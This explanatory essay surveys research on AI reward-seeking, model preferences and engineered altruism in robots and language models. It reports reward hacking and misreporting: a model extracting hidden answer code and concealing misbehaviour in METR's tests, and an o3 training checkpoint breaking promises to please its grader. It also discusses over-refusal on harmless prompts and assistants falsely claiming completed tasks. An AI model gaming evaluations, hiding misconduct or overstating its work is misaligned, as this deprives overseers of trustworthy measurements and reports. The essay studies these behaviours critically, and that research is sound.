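METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating of this kind can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. It was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup.

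| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They show that the model often got its results in ways that the tasks ruled out, but not that it was aiming at a high score. A model would cheat in the same way if it had a habit of looking for hidden tests because this was rewarded in training. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. It also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, which fits the pursuit of a score better than a simple habit. But concealment can also be a learned habit, and METR was mainly testing the model's abilities, not its aims.

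One way to tell a habit from the pursuit of reward is to change what a model believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this method. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can cheat without being reward-seeking, for example if it has simply learned to mark difficult tests as skipped (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, in a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*).

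The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the model had a fixed habit, both copies would use the same quotation marks. If it served users, each copy would follow the users' preference, and if it sought reward, each would follow the grader's. For example, if 90% of programs used double quotes when the grader rewarded them and 20% did when it rewarded single quotes, the gap in the grader's favour would be 70 percentage points.

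The documents have to say that the grader and another party want different things, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. To check the full method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It was less accurate for the user-pleasing model on three other sets of tasks, where that model slightly favoured the grader.

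They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. As training continued, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each time, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

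| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Unlike a warbler feeding a cuckoo, the late model adjusted its behaviour in response to new information about its score, so a fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises can't explain what it did.

These results do not refute Turner's narrower prediction. A model can use the grader's favourite quotation marks and still finish its task. The late model usually did leave its task unfinished when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but it also had a promise to keep. One transcript comes closer to the choice Turner had in mind. A late version of the model, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after finding a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. Højmark and colleagues say they picked their transcripts by hand, so this one does not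 show how common such answers are.

Training a model to cheat can also make it more reward-seeking in general. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on tests. On a point of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without this training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

The experiment covered a limited range of tasks and used versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the evidence that reward-seeking increased was mixed. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. Their measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Even so, the experiment is much better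 evidence of reward-seeking than a high rate of cheating is.

### Soares and Cannell on human evolution

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses human evolution as a warning about the goals that trained AI systems might develop. People now understand inclusive fitness but still don't aim at it. They use contraception, and although parents care about their children, few care that the children have genomes. Soares imagines offering someone the chance to die and be replaced by a being that would spread that person's genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximiser would consider this almost the best possible offer, but most people would be appalled.

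Soares worries that an AI system might come to care about human good only in the way people care about fitness, by pursuing goals that were correlated with it during training. A powerful system could then achieve those goals in ways that do people no good, as saccharin provides sweetness without calories. One reply is that AI systems will live among other agents who need to understand and trust them, so the pressures that made people kind and fair will also act on AI systems. Soares thinks this reply is wishful and misunderstands where human kindness comes from.

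Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that Soares is using the wrong standard. Cannell measures evolutionary success by something like the number of copies of a species' genes, regardless of what individual people aim at. By that measure, he estimates, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or other extinct animals, and as far as he knows there are none.

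The strongest objection, which readers raised in the comments, is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that raise the total number of copies. Suppose each animal in a population leaves 1.1 surviving offspring. A new gene gives its carriers 0.05 more, but lowers everyone's number by 0.3 times the carriers' share of the population. Carriers always leave 0.05 more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves 1.1 + 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.85 offspring, and the population shrinks by 15% each generation. By the relative measure, someone who could raise six children but chooses to have one is doing badly, however many humans there are.

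Cannell answers that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human evolution ended in disaster, but it doesn't address Soares's point about goals. The argument from missing ruins is weak, because only one species on Earth is known to have developed advanced technology, so the absence of failures in the record rests on a single trial.

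Cannell has also accepted that his comparison breaks down if a single AI system suddenly takes over the world. He instead expects many systems that each care about people to some extent and whose other aims largely cancel out. How far those aims cancel out depends on how much they differ between systems.

### Consistent choices

A model may have goals unrelated to its grader. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

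They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 2 and 1 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

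Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like that of the inconsistent vervet described earlier, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

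The rankings were far from impartial. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes in which an AI system replicates, multiplying the reproductive benefit by the copies' similarity to the system. This product resembles the rb in Hamilton's rule. Some models' utilities correlated with these scores at more than 0.5. The researchers call this part of the study preliminary, and a stated preference for being copied is not evidence that a model does anything to get copied.

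More capable models also had more similar rankings. If their goals are similar too, Cannell cannot count on their unwanted aims cancelling out.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, but their main results concern maximising in the economists' sense, which requires only that choices fit a consistent ranking of outcomes. A model that always chose whichever outcome sounded more respectable would also meet that standard. Their open-ended questions better test whether the ranking guides what a model does, but these still measure only stated choices.

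In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such rankings affect how well models work. They first replicated the main finding with seven models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the prompts.

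| First entry in the pair | Second entry in the pair | Share of wins for the first, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to work hard | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

A person who cared which outcome the sponsor funded would presumably try harder for the one she preferred. The models did no better for outcomes they preferred, although they did better when urged to work hard. They may have ignored the promised funding because the competition was imaginary. But they wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful, so the promise could affect their work. At least in these tasks, their behaviour looks more like responding to cues in the prompt than pursuing ranked outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in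 which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

Other critics question how stable or precise the rankings are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context changes preferences that researchers had attributed to the model itself. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) sets a harder test. It takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, identifies a property that makes each one worth choosing, and varies that property's strength in seven steps. For example, a model that would rather receive $1,000 than a parrot should also prefer $2,000 to $1,000.

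Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what other people want. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make up for swapping the first for the second. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such judgments. This is compatible with the finding that models rank their own options consistently, since a model could put the lamps in the right order every time and still give inconsistent amounts. But the inconsistency is a problem for systems meant to help people by estimating their utility functions.

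### Stated and chosen altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 language models' ratings of their own altruism with the choices they made. The models rated themselves on 15 statements, averaging 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also responded three times to each of 17 scenarios in which one option favoured the chooser and the other favoured someone else, such as spending a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour to move house. They chose the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time, with individual models ranging from 47.9% to 85.4%.

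Andric converts the average self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 to 77.5%, since (5.65 − 1) / 6 = 0.775, and concludes that the models overestimate their altruism by about 12 percentage points. But a rating of 5.65 is not a prediction that a model will favour others in 77.5% of these scenarios, and harder scenarios would have widened the gap without any change in the models. Asking each model how it would choose in the scenarios themselves would be more informative. Models with higher ratings tended to favour others more often, but with only 24 models the correlation of 0.36 could be due to chance.

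The choices are also weak evidence of altruism in any of the senses discussed so far. The prompts asked the models to imagine advising a friend, so any sacrifice would be the friend's. The option that favoured others also wasn't always the one that did the most good. In one scenario, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help. An impartial maximiser might wait if the swimmer would probably drown too. The models' choices also depended heavily on the options offered. In a pilot study that included a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

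### What a description has to state

A developer might describe an AI assistant that helps tenants challenge rent increases as prosocial, but the developer first needs to say who benefits. If the assistant saves a tenant $200, the landlord loses $200, so the assistant has helped its user without increasing the total amount of money. An impartial consequentialist would want to know whether the tenant needed the money more than the landlord did, and how the dispute affected anyone else.

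The claim must also specify what the help is being compared with. The tenant is $200 better off than with no help, but $50 worse off than with a free advice service that would have saved her $250.

The developer should then say who loses what. The losses here include the landlord's $200, the tenant's time and the expense of running the system. The assistant has no offspring to lose, so biological altruism does not apply to it in the ordinary sense. If we counted copies of the system as its offspring, most of its help would be mutual benefit, because developers tend to make more copies of systems that people find useful.

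A system can behave differently outside the situations in which it was tested. An assistant that gives honest advice when its instructions mention an audit may not when they omit it, or when its user is a landlord. A description of the system should therefore include the users, tasks and instructions the tests covered, and whether the system had any sign that someone was grading it.

Finally, the developer should say whether the claim is about behaviour, mechanism or motive, because each needs different evidence. Records of tenants' savings can support a claim about behaviour. To support a claim about mechanism, such as that the assistant compares the likely results of different arguments, the developer needs to change the information available to the assistant and test whether its choices change as predicted. A claim about motive, such as that the assistant cares about tenants for their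 own sake, needs further evidence, because a system that sought only a grader's approval could make the same comparisons and give the same advice. A developer who has only the records could accurately report that, in 500 disputes in one city, tenants who used the assistant paid $200 a year less on average than similar tenants who sent a standard letter, and that landlords bore the loss.

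## Building agents that help others

A developer can make artificial agents help others by giving them an objective that counts others' welfare, copying the agents that help and discarding the rest, training them on examples of good choices, or forbidding certain acts. Agents built in any of these ways can help the people their developer had in mind and still harm others.

### One choice, three people

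Suppose a helper, a recipient and an outsider each have a welfare of 10. The helper can do nothing or perform one of three acts. The last two columns of the table show the sum of everyone's welfare, first with kin-like weights (1 for the helper, a half for the recipient and 0 for the outsider) and then with equal weights.

| Act | Helper, recipient, outsider | Do both others end above the helper? | Kin-like weights | Equal weights |
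|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10, 10 | No | 15 | 30 |
| P | 9, 14, 10 | Yes | 16 | 33 |
| Q | 10, 18, 4 | No | 19 | 32 |
| T | 16, 12, 12 | No | 22 | 40 |

A developer might take altruism to mean that others must end up better off than the helper, the definition that failed earlier. Their agent would then accept P and reject T, even though T makes all three better off.

Both agents choose T. If T is unavailable, the agent with kin-like weights chooses Q, which takes 6 units from the outsider to give the recipient 8, while the agent with equal weights chooses P.

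Giving the outsider a little weight does not solve the problem. If that weight is v, Q scores 19 + 4v and P scores 16 + 10v, so the agent prefers P only if v is more than a half, which means the outsider must count for more than the recipient. If Q and doing nothing are the only options, the agent performs Q unless v is at least two thirds. The agent with equal weights also performs Q in that case, because Q scores 32 and doing nothing scores 30. An impartial consequentialist would accept this result. A developer who thinks that outsiders should not be made worse off to help others needs a separate limit on such harm, whatever the weights.

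### Hamilton's rule for robots

Engineers have built weights of this kind into teams of robots. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider robots that each have their own destination and get in one another's way. The cost c is how much a movement sets back the robot's own progress, and the benefit b is how much it advances another robot's. In place of relatedness they put the relative importance of the two tasks:

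r = importance of the other robot's task / importance of its own task.

Each robot first works out the movement that would best serve its own goal. It then adjusts that movement, if necessary, until its own loss is no more than its neighbours' gains, each multiplied by r. Any two robots that come too close push each other apart, so a robot can help a neighbour by changing how hard and in which direction it pushes.

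Two robots that want to swap places would normally block each other. When their tasks are equally important, the rule makes both give way so that they can pass. When one robot's task is less important, that robot backs away from its destination until they can get round each other, and it takes the longer detour. Butler and Egerstedt also simulated eight robots, giving one an importance of a million, another a thousand and the rest 1, and the others moved out of the way of the most important one. These examples each show a single run, with no figures for how much time the rule saved compared with another method. The paper's stronger result is a proof that if all the robots obey the rule, and any robot that affects another is also affected by that robot, any movement away from one goal is offset by movement towards others, weighted by importance.

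This r differs from relatedness in two ways. It can be greater than 1, so a robot may accept a large setback for a small benefit to a more important one. It also has no room for disagreement between helper and helped. Full siblings each give the other a weight of a half, so one may refuse to pay 2 to give the other 3, although the other would gladly see it done. If we multiply both sides of the robots' rule by the importance of the helper's task, it becomes

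helper's importance × c ≤ recipient's importance × b.

Either robot would make the same judgement from these figures, so the rule is closer to impartial consequentialism than to kin selection, although it counts progress on tasks rather than welfare. But it only rules out movements, so a robot that obeys it still starts from its own preferred movement and does not look for the one that would help the team most.

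In later work on mapping dangerous places, the robots do look for the best plan. In Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, each robot has a value λ. Its own utility u is the new information it collects, minus a penalty for covering the same ground as others, minus λ times its exposure to hazards. Robot i then chooses the route that maximises

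v_i = u_i + Σ (λ_j / λ_i) × u_j,

where the sum runs over its teammates. Here c is the utility a robot loses by changing its route, b is what a teammate gains, and r is the ratio of their values. The robots take turns to plan a few steps ahead, and each announces its new route before the next one plans.

If two robots have values of 40 and 15, the lower-valued one gives the other's utility a weight of 40/15, or about 2.7, so it will give up 2 units of its own utility to gain its teammate 1. The higher-valued one gives the other's utility a weight of 15/40, or 0.375, so it will not give up 1 unit to gain its teammate 2. Multiplying each robot's objective v_i by its value λ_i gives the same total for every robot, Σ λ_j × u_j over the whole team. All the robots are therefore maximising a single team score, which the first sacrifice would change by 40 − 30 = 10 and the second by 30 − 40 = −10.

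Butler and colleagues compared these robots with robots that maximised only their own utility, in 50 simulated trials covering five combinations of robot values and risk tolerance. Both kinds mapped the area about equally well, and the most consistent difference was that the altruistic robots kept further apart. In teams whose robots had high or mixed values, the altruistic robots also reduced the total risk weighted by value, because lower-value robots did more of the dangerous exploration. But every trial used the same map, hazards and starting positions, and only the planner's initial guesses varied, so the method may do better or worse elsewhere.

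The team can also get stuck with an inferior plan. Suppose the team score is 8 if two robots both explore the right-hand corridor, 5 if both explore the left and 0 if they separate. Two robots that begin on the left will stay there, because neither can improve the score by moving alone. The paper proves that the robots find the best joint plan only when the team score has a single, well-behaved peak, and real maps may not produce such a score.

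A robot's value multiplies its exposure to hazards, and the team score then multiplies the robot's whole utility by its value again. With values of 40 and 15, the same exposure counts about seven times (1,600/225) as heavily for the expensive robot. The same new information also counts 2.7 times as much when the expensive robot collects it, although it improves the map no more. A designer might want the first effect but would probably not want the second. The robots will act on both, because a maximiser follows its objective as written, including any mistakes.

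Larger mistakes in choosing what to reward have worse results. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) retells a story about a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a child out of the Seine. The dog kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people noticed that it was pushing the children in. He also describes an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling between the same three targets. It never finished the race, but it scored more points than boats that followed the course.

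Neither robot team gives any weight to anyone outside the team. A person standing in the corridor would have a weight of 0, like the outsider in the table, unless the designers counted a collision as a hazard to the robot.

### Breeding robots that share

A developer can let selection produce the helping instead of writing weights. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) did this in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, using simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections in a small neural network. Based on readings from six sensors, the network controlled the robot's two wheels and determined whether it kept or shared each item it delivered. Keeping an item earned the robot c points. Sharing it earned the robot nothing and split b points equally among the other seven members of its group.

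Each population had 200 groups of eight, and robots with more points passed on more copies of their genes. The researchers set relatedness, r, by cloning. If all eight robots were clones, r was 1. With seven clones and one unrelated robot, the chance that two random group members were clones of each other was 42/56, so r was 0.75. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination.

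At first, the genes were random and the robots shared about half of their food. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near half on average but varied widely between populations, since selection favoured neither sharing food nor keeping it. The robots did not calculate relatedness and could not recognise their clones.

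These robots did not maximise the good of their groups. At the lowest ratio of c to b, 0.01, sharing an item gave the others a hundred times what the robot lost. An impartial maximiser would always share at that ratio, but unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar split between robots paired with clones and robots paired with random partners. The clones evolved to help often. The unrelated robots helped less than when they could not see their partner, so they were actively avoiding helping.

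Many derivations of Hamilton's rule assume that mutations have small effects. Impressively, the rule held in Waibel and colleagues' experiment even though over 40% of the mutations they tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. The result does not bear on the dispute about non-additive benefits, because the scoring made benefits additive. The robots also already had the option of sharing, so helping did not have to evolve from scratch.

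In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, robots could help each other through physical work. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots in which each robot could push small tokens alone or large tokens with others. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned a point for every robot in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, whereas related robots worked together on the large ones to their own disadvantage.

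A developer who breeds helpers in this way has to arrange who benefits from whom, but does not have to specify an objective. Cloning can make robots help each other, but it cannot make them help people, who carry none of the robots' genes. For that, the developer would have to make more copies of the robots that helped people most, so their help would count as mutual benefit.

### Teaching a language model to be moral

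Language models already have many habits of helping and refusing when a developer starts to shape them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tried to replace these habits with a utility function. They made two versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. One was meant to be an egoist and the other to be *Homo moralis*, the agent described earlier that gives some weight, k, to what it would earn if everyone did the same. They set k to one half.

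Each version learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. The examples set out the calculation as well as the answer. In one of them, each player gets 81 if both help and 38 if both refuse, while a lone refuser gets 90 and a lone helper 34. The egoist assumes that 28% of partners will return help and that 11% will help after a refusal. If it moves first, helping is worth

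0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16,

and refusing is worth

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.

So it helps. If it moves second it refuses, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34.

The researchers then tested the models on six new sets of payoffs, 50 times each. The table gives the average rate of helping, alongside figures from an earlier experiment with people.

| Player | Moving first | After the partner helped | After the partner refused |
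|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before the training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Egoist version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Homo moralis* version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The original GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have been following a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. Prompting it to be self-interested or moral changed how often it helped, but did not make it respond to the payoffs as either kind of agent should.

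With 400 examples, the *Homo moralis* version responded to the payoffs. In one game, each player got 45 if both helped. If only one helped, the helper got 10 and the other got 90. Players would average 50 if everyone helped when moving first and refused when moving second, so even a Kantian should not return help. The model returned help 32% of the time in that game and every time in the other five.

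The egoist version seems to have learned a rule, "help first, then refuse". It always helped when it moved first, even where its own stated expectations made that a mistake. In the same game, where mutual refusal yielded 15, it expected half of its partners to return help and 47% to help after a refusal. Given those expectations, helping was worth 27.5 and refusing about 50. Lu and colleagues think the cause may be that helping first was the best choice in many of the training examples. The model could match those examples by following the rule, without any arithmetic.

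Both versions departed further from their utility functions in games they were not trained on. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other rejects the proposal, each gets only 10. An egoist offered 15 should accept, but the egoist version rejected that offer every time. Lu and colleagues note that a Kantian would propose an unequal split and accept any offer, yet their *Homo moralis* version always proposed an equal split and accepted unequal ones only about half the time.

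Lu and colleagues also asked the models to imagine riding in a self-driving car that could save either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that protects its passengers and one that saves more lives. For the car that saves more lives, the egoist version answered 87.5 when travelling with a co-worker and 20 when travelling with a relative, while *Homo moralis* answered about 66 in both cases. The egoist version rated the car that protects passengers at 1 with a co-worker and 0 with a relative, whereas people rated it above 40. Lu and colleagues interpret the egoist version's drop from 87.5 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher stakes, but a self-interested passenger should want the car that protects passengers.

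The last test was a market with two sellers, in which the customers are the outsiders. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the first seller's sales depend on both prices:

q₁ = 100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1).

Two sellers who each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all the models charged more than 1.47. The original GPT-4o charged the most and *Homo moralis* the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, two *Homo moralis* sellers often charged slightly less than 1.47.

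Lu and colleagues conclude that moral preferences may make agents compete more steadily. The utility function in the training examples implies the reverse, because a seller that considers what it would earn if both charged the same price has a reason to move towards the monopoly price. With k at one half, the demand formula gives about 1.71 as the price that neither seller would want to change. The function counts only the seller's own profit and gives customers no weight, so something else must explain the models' low prices, which were good for customers. Perhaps the training evoked a general idea of moral behaviour. Each prompt was also tested in only three runs of 300 rounds.

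The training therefore produced two models with clearly different dispositions, which is useful, but it did not reliably make them follow the functions. A developer who wanted to rely on a function would have to work out what it implies in each new setting and check that against the model's behaviour. A learned disposition, like a warbler's feeding rule, can work well where it was formed and fail elsewhere, though some of the failures here benefited the customers.

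### Limits and false alarms

A limit rules out an action regardless of its score. In the exploration study, Butler and colleagues also ran their planner on small wheeled robots, with a separate safety program between the planner and the wheels. The program altered any command that would have caused a collision or taken a robot out of the arena, however highly the planner had scored it.

In the example with three people, forbidding any loss to the outsider would rule out Q. An agent with either set of weights would then choose T, or P if T were unavailable. The developer would not have to find the right weight for the outsider. But the same limit would forbid an act that left the outsider 1 unit worse off and gave the recipient 30. A looser limit, such as a maximum loss of 2, would allow that act, but it would also allow many small harms that could add up.

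Harm to an outsider is much harder to detect than a robot's distance from a wall, so a limit on what a language model may do usually depends on cues in the text. These cues can cause false alarms. Lu and colleagues found that the models often refused to answer the questions about self-driving cars, which mentioned killing although nobody was in danger. The refusals came from safety training the models had received before the researchers trained them. The researchers overcame the refusals by stating, truthfully, that the scenarios were hypothetical and part of a research study, but a user who meant harm could write the same sentence.

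Developers measure this kind of false alarm with tests such as XSTest, which contains harmless requests that use alarming words. A question about how to kill a weed could be one. Lu and colleagues report that their training reduced needless refusals on XSTest and also made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, so the two goals did not conflict in their tests. They did not train the model for either goal.

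A maximiser with a good model of the world would have recognised that the question was hypothetical. It would also have been free to do real harm whenever doing so raised its score. The usual argument for limits is that developers know a few harms they want to prevent much better than they know how to score everything else. This seems right for collisions and the most serious harms, where a false alarm does little harm by comparison. The argument is weaker for everyday advice, where a model that refuses every request containing a worrying word fails many people who need help.

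### Will competition favour selfish systems?

Developers compete for customers, who choose between AI systems. Hendrycks argues that this competition amounts to natural selection and will tend to favour selfish systems. AI systems meet the conditions for selection because they vary, developers copy what works, and some systems spread faster than others. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own design at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this.

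His main reason for expecting selfishness is that limits put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly always, but it has every option the first agent has and more, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. If such agents make more money, rivals will copy them or lose business. Having some careful developers would not prevent this, because the others' agents would outcompete theirs.

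Hendrycks also argues that the processes that made animals and people cooperative will not protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people may eventually have little that a far more capable system needs. Kin selection would favour systems that help similar systems. He observes that people are much more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. The evolved robots support his point about kin selection, since they helped their clones and avoided helping strangers.

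The natural reply is that people do the selecting. Customers choose which assistants to pay for and prefer those that help them, so this selection may reward helpfulness. Hendrycks himself lists usefulness to the user among the traits that make a system more likely to spread.

He adds that appearing useful has the same effect. Suppose one assistant completes 80% of its tasks and admits when it has failed. Another completes 70% and claims to have completed them all. If a customer detects a share q of the false claims, the second assistant appears to succeed

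100 − 30q

per cent of the time. It looks better than the honest one unless q is more than two thirds. Customers who punished an assistant for each lie they caught would need to catch fewer. But checking becomes harder as systems take on work that their users do not understand, so the reply is strongest for tasks with results that people can easily verify.

Even customers who can verify everything choose what is best for themselves. If the recipient in the table were buying the assistant, she would do best with one that performs Q, because she would get 18 from Q, 14 from P and 12 from T. Selection by customers like her would spread assistants that help their users and harm outsiders. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers such assistants, since they spread at outsiders' expense. But it also covers a system that puts one person out of work while benefiting everyone else. Selection for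 systems that are selfish in this sense therefore does not show that they will be indifferent to people in general.

The reply also depends on people continuing to choose. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies into handing over more decisions to AI systems, eventually including the design of new ones. Customers' preferences would then matter less. This is a forecast about institutions, and he does not treat the outcome as inevitable. He thinks coordination between companies and countries could weaken the selection pressure, and he proposes better training objectives, internal restraints on AI systems, and regulation.

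Regulation could change which systems customers prefer without changing the customers themselves. If the law made the buyer compensate the outsider in full, Q would leave the buyer with 18 − 6 = 12, the same as T, and she would do best with an assistant that performs P. The outsider would be safe, but the buyer would still pass over T, the act with the highest total.
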